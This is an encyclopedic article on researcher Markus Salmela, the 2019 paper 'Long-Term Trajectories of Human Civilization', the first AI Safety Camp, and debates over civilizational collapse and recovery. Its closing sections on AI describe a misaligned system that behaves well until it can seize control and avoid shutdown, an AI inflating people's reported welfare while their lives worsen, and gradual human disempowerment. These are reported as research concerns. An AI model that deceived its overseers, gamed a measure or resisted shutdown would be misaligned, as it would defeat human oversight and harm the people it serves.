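# Markus Salmela and the Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization

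## Markus Salmela's documented work on existential risk

Markus Salmela co-authored *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), a paper on the paths civilization could take over the next thousands to trillions of years, with Baum, Armstrong and eleven others. Salmela is listed in the paper as "Independent researcher, Sweden" and on the publisher's page under "Umeå, Sweden". The catalogue of Chalmers University of Technology, where another co-author works, lists no institution for Salmela. Salmela's only other documented work is helping to interview applicants in early 2018 for the first AI Safety Camp, a ten-day research retreat for people who wanted to start working on AI safety.

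Web searches for Markus Salmela's name turn up no sole-authored text, no position at the University of Helsinki, no role in a Finnish existential-risk or effective altruism group, and no part in organising the later camps. The searches did not cover the university's own pages. Mikko Salmela, a Helsinki philosopher who writes about emotion, is a different person.

### Existential risk and the four trajectories

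An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Häggström and Rhodes (2019) take this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Guest editorial*, their introduction to the journal issue that contains the trajectories paper. Under the second half of the definition, a collapse that killed most of the population would count if the survivors and their descendants could never regain what they had lost, but probably not if they recovered within a few centuries.

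Philosophers still disagree about what the loss has to consist of. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on how things turn out or on the prospects at the time. If it depends on prospects, the loss could be one of potential or of expected value, which is the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability. For example, a disaster might leave a flourishing future possible but cut its chance from one in two to one in a million. Nearly all the expected value of that future would be lost, but the potential would be intact if "potential" means the best outcome still possible.

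Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object on political as well as philosophical grounds. They argue that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and so builds in utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.) Their objection has more force against the second half of Bostrom's definition than against the first, because judging that humanity's potential is gone, unlike recognising extinction, requires at least the beginnings of a theory of what humanity ought to become.

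The trajectories paper has a wider subject than existential risk, since it also deals with futures that go well. A long-term trajectory, as Baum and colleagues define it, is the path civilization takes over the whole future period in which it could exist. They count as human any civilization that traces back to the present population, including one led by a successor species or by machines that people or their descendants have built. Over such spans, they point out, genetic drift would probably turn humans into a different species anyway, and the broad definition saves them from asking at every turn whether a given future is still "human". They then sort the possibilities into four classes:

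- In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is, with no radical change in its state or trends.
- In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do civilization significant harm.
- In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs set civilization on a fundamentally different course.
- In an astronomical trajectory, civilization expands beyond Earth.

The classes overlap, since a technological breakthrough could end in catastrophe or carry civilization into space. The authors separate them mainly because each has distinct features and its own scholarly tradition. Work on the status quo comes from demography, economics and sustainability science, and work on catastrophe comes from studies of the aftermath of global disasters. Most work on technological transformation comes from futures studies, and most work on expansion into space comes from astrobiology.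 To the authors' knowledge, nobody had combined these literatures in one formal study before, though they say two works from 2013 cover similar ground: Maher and Baum's article on recovery from global catastrophe, and Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the moral importance of the far future.

They also propose a common format for trajectories, a curve with time on one axis and some attribute of civilization on the other. They leave the second axis unlabelled in their own drawings because population, economic output and quality of life may all lose their present meaning over a million years, and because the choice of what to measure depends on one's ethical theory. The curves therefore show general shapes and give no numerical forecast.

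### The Gothenburg programme

The paper grew out of *Existential risk to humanity*, a guest researcher programme that Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg ran in Sweden from 1 September to 31 October 2017. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, was the chief local organiser, and Anders Sandberg, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was the scientific leader. According to *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*, a Chalmers announcement from before the programme began, the organisers expected more than thirty researchers to attend for at least a week each. They also planned an exercise on 6 September in which officials, academics and company representatives would respond to a sudden collapse in world agriculture, and a public workshop for about eighty people on 7 and 8 September.

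Häggström justified the programme by arguing that technological development had made existential risks greater than they were fifty years earlier, and that researchers seldom looked at all of them together. The Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish research institute, described a more practical aim in *Existential risk to humanity*. It wanted to find pathways that several risks share, so that a single measure in policy, civil defence or technology development might help against more than one of them.

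Most of the work took place in daily discussion seminars, which tended "to go on for hours", as Häggström recalled in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published* (2019). Participants started from differing values. In *Existential risk in Gothenburg* (2017), Sandberg lists among the main themes a challenge to the assumption that the reason to prevent extinction is to maximise future population or total value. Some participants were interested in "modest futures" and in whether people without that goal would still have reason to reduce existential risk. Others raised the possibility of astronomical amounts of suffering and asked how to divide effort between preventing that and preventing extinction.

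Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, led the discussion behind the trajectories paper on 9 September 2017, the day after the public workshop ended. Häggström (2018), in *In the long run*, also credits him with initiating it. The paper's acknowledgments list three other people who commented that day (Johan Wästlund, Aron Vallinder and Rhodes, Häggström's co-editor), but not which of the fourteen authors attended, so Salmela's presence is undocumented.

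The authors come from different fields. Robin Hanson and James Miller are economists. Karin Kuhlemann worked in political science, Matthijs Maas in law and Roman Yampolskiy in computer science. Stuart Armstrong, like Sandberg, was at the Future of Humanity Institute. Kaj Sotala was at the Foundational Research Institute in Germany, Alexey Turchin at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Russia and Timoteus Ekenstedt at Umeå University. Phil Torres, like Salmela, is listed as an independent researcher. The names after Baum are in alphabetical order, so Salmela's ninth place doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

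Häggström and Sotala (2018, *New paper*) both announced the article in August 2018. The publisher put it online on 11 February 2019, and it appeared a month later in a special issue of the journal *Foresight* edited by Häggström and Rhodes. The issue contains ten peer-reviewed papers from the Gothenburg seminars, on subjects including island refuges after a catastrophe and food supply when something blocks the sunlight. Salmela's name appears only on the joint paper.

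### Press reception

GCRI issued a press release in which "an international group of 14 scholars" called for the dedicated study of long-term trajectories. The release, which Häggström reproduces in part, quotes Baum, Yampolskiy and Sandberg. It makes a stronger claim than the article, that long-term effects "must be taken into account" and may be the most important factor in present decisions. In the article's abstract, the authors write that whether to act on such effects depends on both empirical and ethical factors. The release includes a similar caveat further down, that the answer varies with one's ethical perspective.

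On 10 January 2019 the BBC published a long article by Richard Fisher on the dangers of short-term thinking, the first in its "Deep Civilization" series. Fisher presented the four classes of trajectory and described the Gothenburg meeting. Häggström (2019), in *Recognized by the BBC for our work on the long-term future of humanity*, quotes the passage at length and likes Fisher's name for the authors, "the Trajectories group". Swedish public radio had also covered the paper by then. Baum later wrote an essay for BBC Future, *Why Catastrophes Can Change the Course of Humanity*, which according to GCRI draws on the joint work.

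Fisher accurately describes the classes and the main finding, that civilization is more likely to end catastrophically or expand dramatically than to stay as it is. But he simplifies when he writes as if the group all agreed and were all motivated by moral concern for their descendants. The participants in Gothenburg differed considerably over values.

### The first AI Safety Camp

Salmela's other documented contribution, to the AI Safety Camp, dates from the months between the Gothenburg discussion and the paper's publication. The camp began when Linda Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to find people to do AI safety research with. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) A small group of volunteers took up the idea within weeks. Salmela was not one of the six people who announced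 the plan as its organisers.

The organisers wanted to help people who already cared about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, to become active researchers. They saw the small number of experts with time to train newcomers as a bottleneck, so they had participants choose their own projects, form teams, prepare online and then work together in one place, with occasional advice from experts. Linsefors and the other organisers stress in their report on the event that they did not intend to convert anyone to the cause, and that the camp had no teachers. Projects could cover the theory of rational agents, machine learning safety, policy and strategy, or human values.

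The organisers first planned a small pilot in Gran Canaria in April 2018, in an apartment for twelve, with the main event to follow in July. After 32 people applied, most of whom the organisers judged to be strong candidates, they booked a whole hostel and moved the full event to April, which gave them three months less to plan. They invited every applicant to an interview call, "with the help of Markus Salmela", and accepted 25. Four could not come, which left 21 participants in five teams.

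The report has only that phrase on Salmela's role, so it is unclear whether Salmela conducted interviews, arranged them or advised on the selection. The interviews affected the result because they were the step between 32 applications and 25 places, but the selection was not severe, as more than three quarters of applicants got in. A place also depended on finding a team, and the organisers later listed the uncertainty this caused among the things to improve.

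The teams prepared for about six weeks. Some wrote research proposals and received comments from senior researchers, including Stuart Armstrong, another co-author of the trajectories paper. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some items the organisers paid for themselves. The funders included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two private donors. The unspent money went to the next camp.

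By the time of the report, one team had obtained funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to continue its work on bounded rationality, or how agents reason with limited resources. Another team was writing a paper, and a third had published a blog post and was preparing to add its code to a public collection of safety tests. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. The organisers reported these early results themselves, and many participants were already junior researchers, so it is hard to know how much would have happened without the camp. The camp went well as a test of whether volunteers could bring together productive teams in a few months at low cost. Most of the original organisers were exhausted afterwards, and some of the Gran Canaria participants took over the second camp, in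 Prague that October, with the Czech effective altruism association.

### Salmela's views and the joint paper

Salmela's help in selecting participants for a camp on AI safety suggests an interest in the subject and little more. The paper is better evidence of Salmela's views, because co-authors ordinarily accept responsibility for the whole text, but much of that text is conditional. The authors work out what people today should prioritise under time-neutral total utilitarianism, the view that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs and that more in total is better. They write that they chose this view as an illustration and do not endorse it, and they add in a note that some of them disagree with it, without naming anyone. Salmela may hold the view, reject it or be undecided.

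Elsewhere the authors write that they do not believe the long-term future is fixed regardless of what anyone does now, and that they see a wide range of opportunities to influence catastrophic risks, new technologies and the settlement of space. Salmela's co-authorship is evidence of agreement with this wording in 2019. It does not show who drafted the wording, how confident each author was, or what any of them would write today.

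Half of the group also published separately in the same issue of *Foresight*: Häggström, Kuhlemann, Miller, Sandberg, Torres, Turchin (with a co-author from outside the group) and Yampolskiy. Their emphases differ a good deal. Kuhlemann, for example, argues that dramatic catastrophes can distract attention from slower ones already under way, with overpopulation at their core, a concern readers would not guess from the joint paper's discussion of superhuman machines and colonies around other stars. There is no such paper by Salmela, so the joint paper's arguments about collapse, AI and present priorities can only be credited to the group as a whole.

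## Whether civilization can last as it is or recover from collapse

Baum and colleagues plot trajectories as curves over time, and whether civilization appears to be lasting, declining or recovering can depend on which attribute is plotted. If a disaster left a billion survivors whose lives were slightly better on average than lives today, total welfare would fall steeply while average welfare rose a little. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would want to track inequality among the survivors instead. Some philosophers value humanity's survival and flourishing but not its size, so they would mind the smaller population only if it put humanity's survival at risk.

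The choice of what to value can also determine whether the curve lies above or below zero. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and many farm animals suffer in factory farms. The authors think the world's total welfare may already be negative if animals count, and that a switch to lab-grown meat could then raise the curve even if nothing changed for humans. Under theories that give suffering extra weight, a growing human population could count as a loss. The authors therefore ask for a written account of what happens in each trajectory as well as the numbers.

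### Why the status quo is unlikely to last

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" defines the status quo fairly broadly. It allows for serious environmental damage and many new technologies, as long as the two roughly offset each other and people today would still recognise the resulting civilization. For population, the paper uses United Nations projections from 2017, which gave a 95% range of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100, and it counts any population in that range as status quo. The range now looks somewhat outdated. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a 2020 projection in which population peaks soon after mid-century and falls substantially by 2100.

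"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" gives several reasons to doubt that civilization can stay as it is into the distant future. The Sun is growing hotter and larger, and Salmela and his coauthors expect this to make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. MacAskill uses a cautious figure of 500 million years for how long Earth will remain habitable for humans, although he cites one estimate of 1.3 billion. Plants could run short of carbon dioxide before the heat became unbearable, but it is unclear which would happen first. Judging by how often major extinctions have occurred in Earth's history, something would probably end civilization in its present form well before then. Technology and society are also changing quickly, and agriculture and industry have each transformed human life before.

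They then consider the opposing argument that the status quo could hold for a long time. Past upheavals may be a poor guide to the future, civilization may be good at avoiding or absorbing catastrophes, and radical technologies and space travel may prove elusive. They reply that people living inside a civilization are at least as likely to overestimate its durability as to underestimate it, because its present dominance makes it look robust. Its institutions, and even the existence of humans, may have depended on more luck than people inside it can see.

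Over very long periods, civilization is likely to stay as it is only if the risk of radical change is extremely low and stays low. If that risk were a constant one in 10,000 each year, the chance of getting through a million years without a radical change would be about e<sup>−100</sup>, which is practically zero. At one in a million a year, it would be 37%. For the status quo to have a better-than-even chance of lasting 500 million years, the annual risk would have to be around one in a billion.

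The conclusion is less secure over a few thousand years. The Sun and the fossil record have little bearing on that period, so the argument depends mostly on the present pace of change, which could slow. It also depends on what counts as the same civilization. Small changes add up over millennia, and the authors accept that it is a matter of interpretation whether today's civilization is the same one that existed 100 years ago, or even 20 or 30.

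### Surviving the first years

The simplest catastrophe trajectory is extinction, in which population and quality of life fall to zero and stay there. Possible causes include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and runaway AI. But *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* agrees with a 2009 study in which Tonn and MacGregor imagined one disaster after another and found it difficult to reach extinction without a single decisive event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, gives a reason for caution about any such estimate. Extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, so the past provides little evidence for judging how likely it is.

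Survivors of a sub-extinction catastrophe would first need food and water. Most people today get both from systems they do not run. If those systems failed, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are among the world's poorest people now, might be among the best off. People in bunkers or stocked refuges would also have an advantage, as would anyone near a library with books on growing food and purifying water. Survivors' prospects also depend heavily on the type of disaster. A nuclear war would probably destroy cities in the targeted countries, while a pandemic would leave buildings and machines intact. Dust or soot that blocked sunlight could ruin harvests for years, and survivors might then have to live on stored food or on food made from biomass or fossil fuels. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" mostly considers fast catastrophes. Slow ones give people more time to adapt,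 but the harsher conditions may last longer.

Luisa Rodriguez studied this stage in more detail in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), a report for the Forethought Foundation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months. She then asks whether people would die out within about a generation in three cases:

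| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction, in her words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | "very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | "fairly unlikely" |

Her optimism depends heavily on a "grace period", an idea she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Survivors could live on leftover supplies for one to ten years while they learned to farm, fish or forage. She acknowledges discouraging examples, such as the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But she estimates that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow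 their own food. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

### How many people are enough

After the first years, survivors need to produce further generations. Conservation biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest isolated group that is very likely (generally above 90%) to last for many generations. Published estimates for humans range from 150 to 40,000, and some researchers reject any fixed number. As few as 70 people may have founded the populations of both the Americas and Polynesia, and Baum and colleagues infer from this that 100 to 500 might be enough in a favourable environment, such as a purpose-built refuge. The same group could easily fail in a damaged world.

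These numbers refer to people who can meet and have children, so a few thousand survivors scattered among distant bunkers may not be a viable population. Their ages and sexes matter too. Genetic viability doesn't guarantee survival either, since a small island community might last for many generations and then die out from disease, conflict or a natural disaster. A group with access to a continent has a better chance because it can grow.

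Rodriguez, who puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, argues that having many separate groups of survivors would protect humanity. If eight million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of being wiped out, the chance of losing every group would be 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about one in 3,000. It would be 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% with eight groups of a million.

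Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point of her argument is the assumption that the groups' chances of survival are independent. If a shared danger, such as a disease or a lasting change in climate, had a 10% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were. Her argument works best for local dangers like droughts and floods, which are unlikely to strike everywhere at once.

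### Recovering agriculture

Advanced civilization is hard to imagine without agriculture, so recovery would probably depend on whether survivors kept farming or could restart it. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" argues that a larger surviving population is more likely to keep farming. If farming did stop, people soon after the catastrophe would remember that it works and might still find modern seeds and livestock, which thousands of years of breeding have made far more productive than their ancestors. Some modern crops depend on industrial chemicals, but older "heirloom" varieties do not. Later generations might have lost both the memory of farming and the domesticated species, but they could have better land, because soils damaged by industrial farming would have had time to recover.

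If farming did not return quickly, its prospects could depend on the climate. Over the past million years, long cold periods have alternated with warm ones, called interglacials, that came about every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000. Agriculture arose only in the present interglacial, the Holocene, whose climate seems to have been unusually stable as well as warm. Humans may have had mental abilities similar to ours for 250,000 to 300,000 years, a span that includes three interglacials. Since agriculture arose in one of the three, "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" gives one in three as a rough starting estimate of the share of interglacials suitable for agriculture, but describes the data as too sparse for reliable conclusions.

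The estimate looks encouraging if survivors get many attempts. Suppose they live through ten future interglacials, each with an independent one-in-three chance of producing agriculture. The chance that all ten fail is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (2/3)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 98%.

This calculation is much less reliable than it looks. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true rate of 5%, which would give only a 40% chance of success over ten interglacials. It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. Suppose it is equally likely that the success rate is two in three or that some permanent obstacle, such as the loss of suitable crop species, makes it zero. The average rate is still one in three, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%, because further attempts can't overcome a permanent obstacle.

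The survivors' population would also have to last long enough to make each attempt. Ten interglacials at the historical pace would take about a million years. If a population of hunter-gatherers had only an even chance of surviving each 100,000-year cycle, its chance of ever recovering agriculture would be about 25%. But the one-in-three figure describes people who had to invent farming from nothing, and survivors with usable seeds or written instructions could do better.

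The authors cite climate models suggesting that human greenhouse gas emissions will disrupt the glacial cycle, prolonging the present interglacial by 30,000 to 500,000 years. This long warm period would begin hotter than the early Holocene, with risks of desertification and disease. The authors expect the climate to cool gradually once industrial emissions stop, and to pass through a period similar to the early Holocene, though perhaps less stable. They conclude that the net effect of emissions on the recovery of agriculture is unclear.

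MacAskill's notes suggest that farming might survive a long hot period. His best guess is that temperatures would stay roughly level for the first ten thousand years after emissions stop. Major food crops die at between 40 and 50°C. Even with fifteen degrees of warming, he writes, North America, Europe and China would stay below those limits, although parts of the tropics would exceed them for some of the year. This is evidence against heat alone ending farming everywhere, but weaker evidence about whether rainfall and seasons would be steady enough for people to take up farming again.

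Baum and colleagues combine these considerations in a curve, drawn by hand to emphasise how tentative it is. They assign a substantial probability to agriculture never being lost and a much smaller one to its being lost for good. If it is lost and later recovered, the recovery is most likely soon after the catastrophe. Recovery becomes less likely in the hot period, and its likelihood then rises and falls with the interglacials. Like the paper's other curves, this one summarises their judgement and is not the output of a model.

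### Recovering industry

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" is more doubtful about industry. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks but did not industrialise independently. So although only a few thousand years separated the first farms from the first factories, farming may not soon lead to industry. Historians explain the British case in different ways. Robert Allen emphasises expensive labour alongside cheap energy and capital, Joel Mokyr emphasises the Enlightenment and Britain's institutions, and Nicholas Crafts thinks both may have been important. The more conditions industrialisation requires, the less likely a future society is to meet them all at once.

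"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" acknowledges in a note that if industry spreads quickly once it exists, nobody else has time to invent it separately, so the lack of a second case may mean little. The single case therefore leaves the probability of industrialisation wide open and isn't positive evidence that it is rare.

Resources would also be different the second time. People have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels and mined the best metal ores. Survivors could salvage refined metal from ruined cities, some of it in more useful forms than the original ore, but they could not use all of it, since even medieval European forges could not melt iron. Wind and flowing water are fairly easy to exploit, and hydropower returns a lot of energy for the energy invested, at least under modern conditions. Survivors would also know from the ruins that industry is possible, which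 nobody knew before the eighteenth century, but they might blame it for the disaster and reject it.

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" gives industry only a small chance of surviving the catastrophe. If industry is lost but people have agriculture, the paper tentatively treats its return and its permanent loss as about equally likely. It considers permanent loss this likely because Britain's industrial revolution may have been a historical accident, and because an interglacial may allow only a few thousand years for another. The paper also argues that successive civilizations would probably be smaller, mainly because of fossil fuel depletion, but says that nobody can be confident of this yet.

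Taken literally, the sketch makes industry the stage where recovery is most likely to fail. Even with a generous 98% chance of recovering agriculture, a 50% chance of then recovering industry would make the chance of recovering both about 49%. Both inputs are guesses, so the 49% is no more reliable than they are.

### More and less optimistic views of recovery

Later writers have mostly been more optimistic, but they have not all addressed the same question. Rodriguez's 2020 estimates concern extinction within a generation, so they leave open whether the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild industry. MacAskill does address industrial recovery. In a video summarising his chapter on collapse, A Happier World concludes that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it might take centuries. Eighty million people would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC,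 but they would have tools, buildings and a large store of written knowledge.

The video's historical examples give this view limited support. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, and Europe regained its population about two centuries after the Black Death. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and no known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's population. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak. MacAskill warns against treating a shattered society as merely a small one, and compares the mistake to assuming that he could survive now at twenty kilograms because that was a healthy weight for him at six.

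His strongest disagreement with the trajectories paper is over coal. He reports that in 2010 surface deposits still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the 7,400 the world obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, held about 24 exajoules, more than half of the world's total energy use between 1800 and 1850. These figures seriously weaken the claim that fuel depletion already rules out a second industrial revolution. However, survivors might not live near the remaining deposits, and those deposits shrink as mining continues, which the video gives as an extra reason to close coal plants quickly.

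MacAskill also thinks that surviving knowledge would make industrialisation easier than it was the first time, though he concedes that nobody knows when, or whether, the Americas would have industrialised without European conquest. Yet small populations can lose knowledge. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eating fish. The comparison is imperfect because the Tasmanians had no books, but a manual is of little use to people who can't read it or lack the practical skills to follow it.

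Others are less confident. The undated online essay *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that, without easily accessible fossil fuels, industrial civilization could not restart along its original path, and leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal. Haydn Belfield discusses the subject in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he said its main conclusion was that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's, a difference that a curve of population or output would not show.

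Part of the disagreement comes from the word "recovery", which has no standard definition. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, another online essay, defines it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. Recovery in this sense requires more than working farms, and it would bring back the danger of self-caused collapse. MacAskill illustrates the danger with a calculation. Suppose there is a 90% probability that the chance of collapse in a century is 1%, and a 10% probability that it is 40%. The overall chance is then about 5%. If a collapse happens, the probability that the 40% figure is the correct one rises to 82%, and the chance of a second collapse after recovery rises to about 33%. He stresses that more realistic starting assumptions would give a smaller increase.

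Ordinary research could settle some of these disputes. Surveys could establish how much surface coal people could reach with simple equipment, and engineers could test whether charcoal, hydropower and scrap can produce steel and cement on a useful scale. Trials in which untrained people try to learn farming or metalworking from books would help show how much knowledge survives on paper. Better records of earlier interglacials could show whether an unstable climate was what prevented farming, and climate models could estimate how stable the climate of a warmed world would be as it cooled.

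The causes of the industrial revolution are harder to study, because it is the only case. Evidence that Rome or China came close to industrializing and stopped for accidental reasons would support the optimists. If each instead lacked something rare that Britain happened to have, the paper's high estimate of permanent loss would look more reasonable.

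## How advanced AI could change civilization's long-term course

Technological transformation could also move civilization off its present course without a collapse. Baum and colleagues give nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI as examples. They mean technologies that would take civilization much further than present trends could, a break that people often call a technological singularity. They admit that the boundary with the status quo is blurred, because the status quo already includes much technological progress.

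"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" has one paragraph on AI itself. It describes the AI of the late 2010s as powering advances in transport, medicine, finance and the military, but as modest compared with what some people expected to follow. A future AI could be superintelligent, with much greater intellectual capacity than humans, or "superpowerful", with much greater capacity to change the world. An AI could have one of these traits without the other. A highly intelligent system that could only answer questions might have little direct power, while a less intelligent one that controlled factories and weapons might have a lot. The authors write that, depending on its design, such AI could solve many of civilization's problems, create massive new opportunities or cause mass destruction.

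### How the technologies could combine

In nanotechnology, the authors focus on atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products with every atom in its intended place. Some scientists doubt that this is feasible, but ribosomes already build proteins inside cells with this kind of precision, and scanning tunnelling microscopes can do a rudimentary version. If it worked, the technology could make it much easier to provide clean energy, food and medical treatment, and also to make weapons. The authors think biotechnology could be most transformative by changing human nature. Cochlear implants and stimulant drugs are early steps towards giving people far greater physical and mental abilities.

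Each technology could speed up the others. AI could help researchers develop nanotechnology and biotechnology, and nanotechnology could make biotechnology cheap enough for mass use. Biotechnology might in turn help researchers build brain emulations, which are computer simulations detailed enough to reproduce a human mind. These emulations would themselves be a form of AI. Mind uploading would go further by moving existing people's minds into computers. The authors don't say which of these technologies would come first.

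### A fork in the path

In the press release that Sotala reposted, Baum said that civilization could go "in radically different directions, for better or for worse". New technology could end poverty, disease and environmental damage, but people could also use it to mass-produce weapons or engineer deadly pathogens, or AI could get out of control. The authors expect such catastrophes to be more severe than natural ones, and so more likely to cause extinction or the loss of agriculture or industry.

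Small differences in ethics can also lead people to judge the same outcome differently. If people lived contented lives in a virtual world without knowing it, someone who values only welfare might be satisfied, while someone who also values truth would object. Others would deny that the inhabitants were deceived, because they consider a simulated world as real as any other. The authors also raise a possibility they call perhaps even more controversial, that technology could replace humanity with something superior and so greatly increase the total value on Earth. Since they count machine successors as part of human civilization, the curve for such a future could rise steeply with no humans left alive.

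If civilization stays on Earth, even the best version of this curve would level off, because the planet has limited space, matter and sunlight. It would then drop to zero at about the time a status quo civilization would end. The curve could go further only if civilization expanded into space.

The authors believe that equally severe catastrophes would lead to broadly similar trajectories, whether or not advanced technology caused them. This is plausible for an engineered pandemic, whose survivors would have the planet to themselves, but doubtful for AI. Survivors of an AI takeover might have to share the planet with the system that defeated them, which could stop them from rebuilding. The chances of recovering agriculture and industry after other disasters would then be a poor guide to their chances.

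### When the curve falls below zero

The authors allow one exception, a kind of trajectory they associate with transformative technology in particular. Quality of life can be negative, although population cannot. They count an experience as negative if the person would judge it, taken on its own, to be worse than no experience, which is why patients want anaesthesia. The experience has to be judged on its own because a wounded soldier may prefer to stay conscious through great pain in order to survive. If negative experiences outweigh positive ones across the whole population, the curve lies below zero.

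Leaving animals aside, the authors think total welfare is decidedly positive today and would probably remain so in most status quo futures, because people adapt to hardship. They cite a 2001 study in which sex workers in the slums of Calcutta reported a reasonable quality of life. They accept that totalitarian and genocidal regimes may be exceptions.

Transformative technology could defeat this capacity to adapt. A small group that controlled the technology could enslave everyone else or torment them for pleasure. Autonomous systems could also take control and inflict such harm themselves. Even an AI designed to improve people's experience could make it worse, because the subtleties of human psychology are hard to specify for a machine. For example, if the system measured welfare by what people reported, it could find ways to make their reports more positive while their lives got worse.

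Mind uploading would make the stakes much higher, because uploaded minds could live through what felt like thousands of years in a few calendar years. Suppose that eight billion people each have one unit of positive experience a year. Suppose also that ten million uploaded minds run a thousand times faster than a brain and have one unit of negative experience per subjective year. In one calendar year the total is

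8 billion − (10 million × 1,000) = −2 billion.

The uploaded population is 800 times smaller, but its suffering outweighs everyone else's happiness. The calculation relies on the disputable assumptions that uploaded minds are conscious and that a subjective year counts in full however quickly it passes.

The authors show that a future of negative value is conceivable, but they don't estimate how likely it is. The evidence on adaptation offers limited reassurance. It comes from people with ordinary human minds, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if someone could alter those minds or keep them running indefinitely.

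### From the paper's "modest" AI to the end of 2026

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" gives no probability that AI will surpass humans, no date by which it might, and no account of how anyone would make it safe, though it does sketch tentative probability curves for recovery after a disaster. Events therefore can't refute its treatment of AI, but readers also can't use it to judge how soon AI might change civilization's course or which outcome is more likely.

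Google DeepMind now uses AI to write more than 75% of its production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

It is less clear how much this speeds up the development of AI itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing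 capabilities. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

AI can make a major contribution to research without setting off an explosion in its pace. Suppose that writing code takes half the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes this half ten times faster. Development as a whole would then be about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, development could be no more than twice as fast until AI also shortened the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. The gain could be smaller still if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

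### Abrupt, gradual or slowed by institutions

Those who expect an abrupt break think such limits will give way once AI can do all of AI research, because each generation can then build a better one faster, and people may have little time to react. A system whose goals differ from its makers' could behave well until it was strong enough to take control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) includes work by Roman Yampolskiy, a co-author of the trajectories paper, among accounts of AI rapidly seizing control.

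In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which people lose influence without any such betrayal. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Workers replaced by AI lose their income and their leverage. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

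Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make it difficult for people to resist, even if they notice what is happening. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of replacing more people with AI. Schools, employers and students would also have less reason to invest in skills that AI was about to make redundant. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent these outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing them.

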